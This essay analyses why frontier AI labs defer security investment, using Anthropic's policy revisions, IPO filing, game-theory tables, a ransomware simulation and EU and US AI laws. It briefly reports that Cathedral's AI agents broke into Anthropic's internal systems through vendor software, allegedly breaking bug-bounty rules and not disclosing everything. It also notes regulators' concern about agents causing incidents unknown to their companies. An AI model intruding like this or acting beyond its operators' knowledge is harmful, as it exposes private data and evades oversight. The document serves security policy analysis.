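OpenAI's condition that it keep its standards above its rival's limits how far standards can fall. If two labs both followed this rule, neither could undercut the other, but both could still lower their standards to just above those of a careless third lab.

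Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the new version dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier clause let Anthropic relax its requirements only if a rival was behaving dangerously, whereas the new terms excuse it from pausing even if a nearly as advanced rival is being careful. If, as Brundage observed, no lab is ever more than a few months ahead, Anthropic may seldom have to pause.

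Anthropic built the new version around published roadmaps and risk reports. These can show outsiders that the company has put work off, but they don't force it to stop. The same is true of any goal of resisting attacks by states, because a lab that is allowed to continue without reaching the goal can defer the work for as long as it likes.

The claim that one lab's restraint achieves little is partly right, and a calculation shows when. Suppose several labs have equally capable models, and each lab has a 20 percent chance of losing its model weights to a thief. Better security would cut a lab's chance to 2 percent. The table gives the chance that a thief gets at least one of the models, assuming the thefts are independent.

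| Number of equal labs | No lab improves | One lab improves | Every lab improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% | 10% |

With five equal labs, strong security at one lab hardly reduces the danger to the public. The effect may be even smaller than the table suggests, because a thief can target a lab with weaker security instead. But if one lab has a much better model than the others, the first row applies, and the danger depends almost entirely on that lab's security. Anthropic's argument is therefore weakest when Anthropic is ahead, which is presumably why it kept the pause for that case.

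Every lab can make the same argument by pointing to the others, so all five stay at 67 percent although all of them would prefer 10 percent. Promises could solve this if labs could check that their competitors were keeping them. ailabwatch doubts that they can, because a lab has no easy way to prove how secure it is even if it wants to. Each lab then has reason to suspect that the others are doing less than they promised.

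### Who could enforce the policy

Anthropic wrote its policy and can rewrite it, so enforcement depends largely on who controls the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This duty leaves directors a lot of room, and a board could honestly conclude that keeping up with competitors serves humanity better than a pause.

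The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The trustees are supposed to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust could in principle replace directors who neglect security, but it would first have to learn of the neglect. Aschenbrenner's account of OpenAI suggests that managers may resent an employee who reports security problems to the board.

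The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, so outside shareholders could not outvote them. This protects a security program from outside shareholders who want faster releases, but it also prevents those who want better security from outvoting the founders. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a sound governance body rather than one focused on AI safety.

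In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace its development of AI, and Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The evaluators could make its security more transparent, but access alone does not let them stop a release. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept the evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

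Amodei sounded firmer on the day the shares began trading. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised to pace the training and deployment of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. The promise is broader than ASL-3 but harder to enforce, because he specified no security level or model ability that would trigger a delay. If Anthropic released a model that critics thought was poorly protected, Amodei could reply that he was confident in it.

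### The Cathedral test

In late October 2026, news broke that Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, had got into some of Anthropic's internal systems while testing the company under its bug bounty program. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's AI agents got in through flaws in outside vendors' business software and reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages.

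Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic shut off the access the same day.

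The fullest account of the dispute that followed is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Washington Post report. Cathedral turned to the vendors' products only after trying for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failing. Anthropic said it had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and it disabled the affected products until the vendors confirmed repairs. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the program's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. Cathedral sells security tools to the government and businesses, so it gains from a dramatic result, while Anthropic was about to sell shares and had a strong incentive to play the result down.

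Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. Every company that connects outside software to its systems takes this risk, he said, but Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

The test closely follows Böhme and Moore's weakest-link model. Anthropic had blocked the direct route, the attacker switched to an easier one, and Anthropic blocked that too. Reacting was enough in this case because the loss was small, Anthropic noticed it, and it could switch the software off within hours. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security told TechRadar that only independent verification could show that the routes were closed.

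Anthropic says nothing in the test broke its ASL-3 promise, which concerned the theft of weights. A promise about one asset can encourage a lab to defer work on the others, since engineers with a deadline for the weights have less time for the sales software. Some of the Slack messages discussed advanced models, much like the material a hacker copied from OpenAI in 2023. If algorithmic secrets are as valuable as Aschenbrenner believes, a lab could keep its promise about weights and still lose much of what a rival wants.

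Outside software also creates security debt that Anthropic can only partly reduce. It can't rewrite a vendor's program, but it can limit what the program can access. Checking every connection takes staff time and can delay tools that teams such as sales want quickly.

### What is scarce at Anthropic

A startup with six engineers may put off security because it can't afford it. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026, according to filing figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Together these equaled more than nine-tenths of the $141.1 billion it had ever raised, and their total was almost unchanged three months later. The $900 million security budget that suited society rather than the lab in the earlier example would have taken less than 1 percent of that total.

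The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. Anthropic's cash would cover almost two years of payments at that rate even if it earned nothing, and its revenue was nearly $17 billion in the third quarter alone. A shortage of money could still be a constraint on SL5 facilities, which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars, but it can't explain putting off ordinary work such as checking vendors' software.

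Staff are much scarcer than cash at Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. A security project that needed 500 engineers for a year, at an assumed cost of $1 million each, would use 0.4 percent of the company's cash but more than 9 percent of its staff. Microsoft's second repair, at about 31,000 person-years, would occupy everyone at Anthropic for nearly six years. At the same assumed cost per person, it would cost $31 billion, which Anthropic could have paid from its savings.

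Anthropic can hire engineers and pay outside firms to test its systems, but new engineers need months to learn how a lab's systems work, and experienced ones have to teach them. Rapid hiring also creates a security risk, and Anthropic warned investors that someone might take a job there under a false identity. Amodei seems to see a similar constraint. On the day of the listing, he said the company would have to direct more of its talent toward "double- and triple-checking" that its systems are safe and secure.

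If engineers' time is the limit, the order of the work matters more than the budget. ailabwatch suggests that labs start with security work that AI will not speed up much and work that will let AI take over later projects. Brockman's defense of waiting, that better models make repairs cheaper, is sensible for some security work but not all of it. For example, a lab could decide this year which employees may access the weights and leave some of the search for coding errors to next year's model.

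Delay also costs money. Anthropic's revenue was 47 percent higher in the third quarter than in the second, which is growth of about 3 percent a week. If that growth had come two weeks later, third-quarter revenue would have been about 6 percent, or roughly $1 billion, lower. That is twice the assumed cost of the 500 engineers. The loss in profit would have been smaller, because Anthropic also pays to serve its customers. Most security projects also would not delay the whole company. Still, a manager who compares a project's wages with the cost of a late release will worry mainly about the release.

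Computing power is the other limit. Anthropic told investors that it might fall behind its competitors if it could not get enough computing power or used it badly, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If a security measure made a lab's chips do 2 percent less work, or left 2 percent of them idle in an isolated building, it would waste about $1.4 billion of the $69.8 billion due within a year. When chips are scarce, the lab may not be able to buy replacements at any price.

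With a large bank balance, the lab can therefore no longer blame a lack of money for deferring security, but it has no new reason to stop deferring. In Gordon and Loeb's model, the amount of security worth buying doesn't depend on how much cash the firm has. If the main drawback of security is that it slows research, a richer lab will make the same choice as a poorer one when both would bear the same losses from a breach.

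### Theft in the prospectus

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in the October filing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned of hackers gaining access to its models, other intellectual property, financial information and users' personal data. The company named states, state-sponsored groups and its own insiders as possible thieves. It also warned investors about hires with false identities and said outsiders might pressure employees into sharing sensitive data. Anthropic had left some of these attackers out of the ASL-3 standard.

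A company has good reason to list every risk it can think of, because investors may sue over one it left out. The warnings are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic considers a theft likely. They also don't give investors the information a buyer of security would want, such as the chance of a theft or the security work the company has put off.

Anthropic also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, a risk that bears more directly on deferral. It said AI's contribution to its own research could bring progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Yet in Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, using AI to build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. More cash would not relieve this problem, and might worsen it by paying for faster progress.

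Anthropic went ahead with the offering on November 18, selling shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial offering, and companies including Nvidia and Microsoft bought another $26 billion of shares privately. News of the Cathedral test had broken only three weeks earlier. Investors might have paid more without that news, but they did not treat it as a serious threat to the business.

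Going public could nevertheless make Anthropic more careful. If the company were valued at $2 trillion, a theft that lowered its share price by 1 percent would cost shareholders $20 billion, compared with the private loss of $1.6 billion in the earlier example. Using the larger loss in the same formula raises the lab's best security spending from $100 million to about $607 million. The calculation assumes that investors learn of the theft.

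## Minimum security rules

A firm can't rewrite a legal minimum the way Anthropic could rewrite its own policy. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) uses simulated companies to test whether such a minimum leaves anyone better off, because this is hard to test on real ones.

### A 2 percent minimum in a simulated economy

The simulation has 5,000 companies, 200 insurers and 50 ransomware gangs, which lock a company's files until it pays a ransom. Hastings and Sethumadhavan took many of the starting values from published data. Company sizes follow those of the world's 1,000 most valuable firms, and ransoms and recovery costs come from an industry survey. A successful attack on a $1 billion company costs it about $2 million in ransom and $3 million in recovery.

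In the model, a company's security is the chance that it stops an attack. The average starts at 28 percent, which is roughly what a company achieves by spending 1 percent of its resources. Each further dollar adds less protection. Protection also wears off, because two thirds of the spending lasts for only one round and the rest loses 40 percent of its value every round.

In each round, a company estimates its risk from the share of companies that paid ransoms in the round before. It then does nothing, buys insurance, or spends the best amount on security, whichever has the lowest expected loss. Each gang picks 100 companies at random and attacks those it expects to profit from, if it can afford to. A gang that wins keeps the ransom and can spend it on later attacks. The game stops when one side has no money left or when 50 rounds pass without an attack.

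| Required security spending per round | Result for the companies |
|---|---|
| None | They lost everything in all 100 runs |
| 1% | They lost everything, mostly to security spending |
| 2% | Attacks soon stopped, and they kept a sizeable part of their wealth |
| 3% to 5% | Attacks soon stopped, but they spent more than they needed to |

Without a minimum security rule, most companies began by doing nothing, because risking a ransom was cheaper than paying for protection. Average security fell almost to zero. The gangs collected about $17 trillion in ransoms and spent about $300 billion. Each company had calculated correctly for itself, but none counted the external loss it caused when its ransom payments financed attacks on the others.

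The 2 percent rule stopped the attacks by making them unprofitable while the gangs were still poor. By the study's formulas, a gang earns $3 for every dollar it spends when companies stop 28 percent of attacks, breaks even at about 54 percent, and gets back 50 cents at 70 percent. Average security passed 70 percent within about ten rounds under the 2 percent rule. It took about 600 rounds to reach that level under the 1 percent rule, and meanwhile the gangs survived by attacking small, weakly protected companies.

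Hastings and Sethumadhavan conclude that security is a "weakest-link game", in which careless companies determine what happens to careful ones. Their result also depends heavily on when the game stops. Companies in the main version earn no income, so one that spends 2 percent of its remaining wealth every round has about 36 percent left after 50 rounds. The game ends around then because the attacks have stopped. Over 700 rounds, the 2 percent rule would have used up nearly everything the companies owned, much as the 1 percent rule did.

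Real companies earn income, and Hastings and Sethumadhavan also tried a version of their model in which wealth grows. With no minimum and growth of at least 1 percent a round, the companies let their security fall to zero and still grew faster than the gangs could rob them. This result shows why a fast-growing firm might defer security investment. Hastings and Sethumadhavan drew no strong conclusion from it because small changes in the growth rate completely changed the outcome. They did not report what a minimum would do in a growing economy.

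Although the companies are described as "perfectly calculating", each looks only one round ahead, so it never considers that the gangs will be richer later. The model also assumes that every required dollar buys real protection. If half of the required 2 percent went on paperwork, the companies would have about as much protection as 1 percent buys, and at 1 percent they lost everything.

The 2 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what an AI lab should spend. A foreign intelligence service doesn't need to profit from its thefts, and no security minimum that labs could afford would bankrupt it. But the companies failed because none of them accounted for how its own weakness affected the others, and that problem carries over to labs.

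### Going first and going together

A common rule could also end what Aschenbrenner called a tragedy of the commons. Suppose two labs have equally good models (the figures here are again invented). A security project would cost each lab $300 million, save it $500 million in expected losses from theft, and delay its next model by two weeks. If only one lab accepts the delay, it loses $1 billion in profit to its rival, but if both do, no customers switch. The table shows each lab's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

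| | Lab B defers | Lab B does the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A defers** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +1,000, B: −800 |
| **Lab A does the work** | A: −800, B: +1,000 | A: +200, B: +200 |

Each lab earns more by deferring, whatever the other does. Both therefore defer, although both would be $200 million better off if both did the work. A rule that binds them equally removes the $1 billion penalty for going first, and the project then pays for itself.

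Labs would not always welcome such a rule. If the project saved each lab only $160 million, as in the earlier example of a lab's promise, each would lose $140 million under a common rule. That is far less than the $1.14 billion a lab would lose by going first, but the labs would still have reason to lobby against the rule, even if the public gained billions.

Some labs have asked for common standards. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that industry-led practices developed alongside government oversight could prevent a "race to the bottom". Even if labs could check on each other, such an agreement would hold only if breaking it cost more than the $800 million that a lab in the example gains by deferring security work while its rival does it.

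### What the rules require of labs

Among the laws that apply to frontier labs, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring security itself. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This duty has applied since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce it through its AI Office. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission can demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines.

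The Act does not specify what counts as "adequate". Labs can follow a code of practice to show compliance, though Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may do so by other means. Labs that sign the code agree to name the attackers their defenses should stop, including outside criminals and insiders, and to choose protections suited to those attackers.

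Three US states have passed frontier AI laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds their core requirements substantially the same. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it protects its model weights. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois requirement on weights as covering unauthorized modification or transfer of unreleased weights. None of the three laws specifies how strong the protection must be.

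Illinois added a yearly audit by an independent firm for frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislature had initially passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of strong influence from industry (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026)).

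At the federal level, there was only a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

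| Rule | Security it requires | Who checks | In force from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Adequate" protection of the model and its infrastructure | AI Office | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Protection matched to attackers the lab names | AI Office | August 2025, for labs that sign | None of its own |
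| California SB 53 | A published framework that covers weights, which the lab must follow | Attorney general | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | State regulators and attorney general | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Independent auditor and attorney general | January 2028 for the framework | Civil penalties |
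| White House accord | Internal controls | External auditor and board committee | September 2026 | None |

One small Illinois requirement takes effect earlier. From January 2027, developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts. Carahsoft, a technology reseller, lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing.

### Which rules make deferral more expensive

In the earlier example of a lab's promise, a penalty above $140 million made the lab start its security work on time, but a lab that had fallen behind would catch up only if the penalty exceeded $1.34 billion.

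A lab with $50 billion in yearly turnover would risk an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion. If it expected a 10 percent chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine would be $150 million, just enough to make it start on time but much too little to make it stop and catch up later. The AI Act can therefore make deferral more expensive, provided labs expect the AI Office to find weak security and judge it inadequate. A state penalty of $1 million could not change the decision even if it were certain to be imposed, unless a court counted more than 140 separate violations.

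The state laws are more useful for holding a lab to its commitments. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a large developer must publish, implement and comply with its framework. A lab may still change the framework, but in Illinois it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Anthropic could still exclude insiders from its security standard shortly before a deadline, but it would have to justify the change publicly, and outsiders could compare that justification with the timing.

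This is a modest improvement on a voluntary policy, but it gives labs that worry about failing an audit a reason to promise less. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that Illinois's auditors will check whether companies meet their own standards. A lab that promises to stop criminal groups and insiders could therefore fail an audit that it would easily pass if it promised only "appropriate measures". Publishing the frameworks might have the opposite effect if large customers read them and prefer specific ones, but nobody will know which effect is stronger until the audits begin.

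The White House accord does least to discourage deferral. A company that ignored it would risk only its reputation and its standing with the administration, and an auditor who reports to the company's own board might never tell the public. The accord's one advantage over the Illinois law is that the companies agreed to outside audits now rather than in 2028.

### The Commission's requests for information

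The Commission first used the AI Act's enforcement powers in late August 2026, when it asked leading developers about their security. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported the request. According to Nemko Digital's summary, the questions covered physical safeguards and measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked what access labs gave outside evaluators and whether they acted on the evaluators' advice.

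These requests are legally binding. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a lab risks a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and that the AI Office can examine the model if the answers are not enough. A manager who has put off security work must either admit it to a regulator or risk a fine for hiding it. That raises the cost of deferral a little, even before anyone defines "adequate".

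The companies replied, and the AI Office was still studying their answers in November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On November 6 the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their AI agents had caused that year, which of those had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing.

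Her remark points to a limit on any rule that depends on reports from labs. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The letter asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. Before the summer, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, while Anthropic alone employs about 5,300. The Commission also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could matter more than extra staff because employees at OpenAI knew about the weaknesses there long before any regulator asked.

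The AI Act's scope is also uncertain. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers believe the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Act might not apply to the best-documented deferral at OpenAI, in which executives declined to delay tests of new models to allow for better monitoring. The exemption might also cover a lab that had trained a model but not yet sold it, even though the model's weights would already be worth stealing. The Illinois law expressly covers unreleased weights and requires a lab to review its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house.

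By late November the Commission had reported only asking questions, and Virkkunen described formal investigations as a possible next step. A lab deciding in December 2026 whether to defer a security project therefore faced a large maximum fine but had no example of anyone paying it.

### SL3 as a legal benchmark

A regulator could replace "adequate" with a published standard, most obviously RAND's detailed version of SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. RAND estimates that a lab could introduce the SL3 controls in 6 to 12 months, so a law could give labs a year to comply. After that, a lab that had deferred the work would be breaking the law, and an auditor could identify which control was missing.

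Labs could move in this direction without a new law. Illinois requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A lab that wrote SL3 into its framework would have to follow it, and the auditor would have a specific standard to check against. Each state law also applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. One state that required SL3 could therefore in effect set the rule for nearly every major lab.

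But a list of controls can mislead an auditor. A lab that has finished 261 of the 262 is 99.6 percent compliant, yet it may still lose its model if the missing control is the one that stops someone with a stolen employee account from reaching the weights. A law would need to combine the list with tests by skilled attackers.

The standard also does not require protection against the attackers governments fear most. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposes requirements that increase with the danger a model poses. Low-risk models would face almost no regulation, while developers of the riskiest would need government-audited data centers, security clearances for staff, and rules treating models and training methods as state secrets. He does not estimate what this would cost. Some of the technology for SL5 does not exist yet, so a law requiring SL5 immediately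 would effectively ban frontier development. A more practical law would set a deadline for SL3 and require labs to begin the slow parts of SL5, such as designing buildings and chips.

### The case against mandates

Those who favor light regulation argue, in Arnold's summary, that labs have strong reasons to behave responsibly without a mandate because they already want to avoid disaster and a Chinese lead. This is partly true, but the lab in the earlier example had reason to spend only a ninth of what was best for society, and even a well-intentioned lab is at a disadvantage if it goes first.

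A more serious worry is that firms will produce the required documents without improving their security. Under a mandate that judged firms by their documents, Uber would have counted as improved once it had a written security program, but its second, larger breach came two years later. Arnold similarly objects to mandatory transparency proposals such as Dario Amodei's, arguing that disclosure cannot protect a lab from espionage. He is right that a published framework doesn't stop a thief, but without one, outsiders may not know which security work a lab has put off. Regulators can reduce empty compliance by testing a lab's security directly, for example by hiring attackers and requiring the lab to fix whatever weaknesses they exploit. Such tests are expensive and, as Ladish warned, can't fully imitate an attack by a state.

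Foreign competition weakens the argument for a common rule. In the two-lab example, the rule worked because no customers switched labs when both accepted the delay. Suppose a foreign lab not bound by the rule took a fifth of each domestic lab's $1 billion in profit. Each domestic lab would save $500 million in expected losses, but it would spend $300 million and lose $200 million to the foreign rival, so the project would only break even. If the rival took more, both domestic labs would be worse off under the rule.

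How much a foreign lab could gain from these rules depends on where it sells. The EU and state laws apply to foreign developers that offer their models there, so a Chinese lab must follow them in those markets but not in China. A theft could also help a foreign rival more than a short delay would. A two-week delay shortens a lab's lead by two weeks, whereas a rival that copies the lab's best model may close a gap of several months at once. Security rules are therefore unlikely to make a lab lose its lead if they prevent thefts, but they could if they mostly produce paperwork.

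Standards may also go out of date. If AI makes old flaws much easier to exploit, as Securosis expects, a list of controls from 2026 could be inadequate by 2028, and a lab might keep following it because the law requires it. The usual remedy is to write the law as a goal, such as stopping a criminal group of a given size, and let experts revise the list. Illinois takes a small step in this direction by requiring labs to review their frameworks every year. But a goal is harder to enforce than a list, since a lab can always claim to have met it until someone breaks in. Industry-led standards could change faster than legislation, but companies would then be writing their own rules, and Anthropic's insider exception illustrates the risk of that.

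Small firms have the strongest complaint against a fixed list of controls. If each of SL3's 262 controls took three days, the startup with six engineers would need 786 working days, more than half of its engineers' time for a year. The state laws avoid this by reserving their heaviest duties for large companies. They also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models exceed that threshold now, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

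An exemption of this kind makes sense for model weights, because a startup that sells payroll software has none that would interest a state. It makes less sense for ransomware, because the gangs in the simulation survived by attacking small, weak companies. A minimum that grows with the firm would be easier on small firms than a fixed list of requirements. At two percent of engineering time, for example, the six engineers would spend about 30 working days a year on security, enough to build the access controls they were thinking of putting off.

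## Disclosure, liability, insurance and public money

A regulator can set a minimum level of security that a firm must have. A government can also leave that decision to the firm and change what the firm pays for a breach or for preventing one. Disclosure laws and liability make a breach more expensive for the firm. Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a regular premium, which an insurer can lower for careful customers. Public money reduces the firm's cost of security work.

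### What breach notices achieved

In 2002 California became the first US state to require companies to tell customers when someone steals their personal data. By 2018 all fifty states had such a law, according to *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023). Supporters expected these laws to reduce identity theft in two ways. People who hear about a theft can close accounts or freeze their credit records, and a firm that would have to announce a breach has more reason to prevent one.

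Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, tested whether identity theft fell. They counted victims' reports to the Federal Trade Commission for each state and half-year from 2002 to 2009, which gave them 800 observations. By the end of that period 45 states had a notification law, but they had adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare a state that had just adopted a law with states that had not yet done so. The researchers also allowed for income, unemployment, related credit laws and other kinds of fraud.

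This comparison would mislead if states had passed their laws because identity theft was rising. Romanosky and colleagues checked and found no sign that the states with the most identity theft had acted sooner. A working version of the study estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 5.7 percent on average. The published estimate was 6.1 percent, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016). The data are incomplete because many victims never complain to the FTC.

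The study can't show how much of the fall came from people protecting themselves and how much from firms improving their security. Many people ignore the notices. *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) cites the data broker ChoicePoint, which offered victims free credit monitoring and insurance after a breach. More than 90 percent of them did not take up the offer.

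For stolen model weights, the effect of disclosure laws on firms matters most, because members of the public can't protect themselves with anything like a credit freeze. The evidence for that effect is weaker. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, compared how quickly 213,810 companies inside and outside California updated the software that runs their websites. The California law led firms based there to run software about ten days newer on average, and those with the most popular websites to run software about a month newer. He called the effect modest, although website software is only one part of a firm's security.

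*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* reports no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states adopted notification laws. But these counts are hard to interpret because, as Romanosky and colleagues point out, a new law forces firms to report breaches they would once have kept quiet, so reported breaches can rise even while actual breaches fall.

Exemptions from breach notification laws may influence firms more than the duty to notify. Many states excuse a company from notifying customers if the stolen data were encrypted, and Murciano-Goroff cites research by Miller and Tucker in which hospitals in states with notification laws encrypted more of their data. A disclosure law for AI labs could similarly reward a particular protection, for example by allowing a simpler report when a lab can show that a thief got only encrypted weights.

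### Whether a lab must report stolen weights

State breach notification laws cover personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security or driver's license number. A thief who copies only an AI lab's model weights takes no such records, so these laws don't require the lab to tell anyone.

Since December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, has separately required most listed companies to tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule covers any information on a company's systems, including model weights. It has applied to Anthropic since the company's shares began trading in November 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own offering in the summer of 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft,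 Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, but the rule does not apply to private companies.

This test depends on the company's own loss. In the earlier example, a theft cost the lab $1.6 billion and society $40 billion. For a company worth $2 trillion, $1.6 billion is 0.08 percent of its value, so its lawyers could argue that the theft was not material. The other $38.4 billion would count only if investors expected the company to bear some of it, perhaps through lawsuits or new regulation. The attorney general can also delay a report that would endanger national security, and this power is likely to matter most for the thefts that governments fear.

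The laws written for AI labs only partly close this gap. California's SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights to the state if the theft results in death or injury, but a lab may learn of that harm much later or never. Labs that sign the EU's code of practice agree to report stolen weights to the AI Office within days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

On September 30, 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked about their defenses and requested data on every known attempt by China or other hostile groups to gain illegal access to their model weights (Alper, Reuters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). Khanna warned that China could erase the American lead in AI with a single theft of weights, and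 that a country's security had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Two Republican senators, Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, had sent similar questions to nine AI companies in April, according to *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). They asked Amazon, for example, how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to model weights, according to *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (Axios, 2026). A letter from a member of Congress is not a subpoena, so a company can decline to answer or describe only the espionage attempts it stopped.

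A legal duty to report thefts would work better if labs could report in confidence. Suppose news of a theft would cost a lab $1.6 billion in lost business, and a theft it hides has a 5 percent chance of becoming public. If the law required a public announcement, a lab that considered only its own losses would obey only if the penalty for hiding the theft exceeded about $30 billion. If the lab could report privately to a government agency at a cost of $50 million, and the chance of the theft becoming public stayed at 5 percent, a penalty above $1 billion would be enough. The maximum EU fine for a lab with $50 billion in turnover is $1.5 billion.

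A confidential report of a theft would let a government warn other labs and prepare for misuse, but it would not help customers choose a safer lab. Labs cannot report thefts they never detect, and a reporting duty could discourage them from looking unless the law also required monitoring.

### How much of the damage a firm should pay for

Liability turns external loss into private loss by requiring a firm to pay for harm to others. In Lam's model, making a software vendor pay for all of that harm can distort its spending.

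The vendor in the model can spend money on preventing attacks and on finding flaws before attackers do. When it finds a flaw first, it can warn its customers, who can then protect themselves, for example by installing a patch. Protecting themselves costs customers time and money that the vendor does not have to repay. A vendor liable for all the damage therefore overvalues warnings, and spends too much on finding flaws and too little on preventing attacks.

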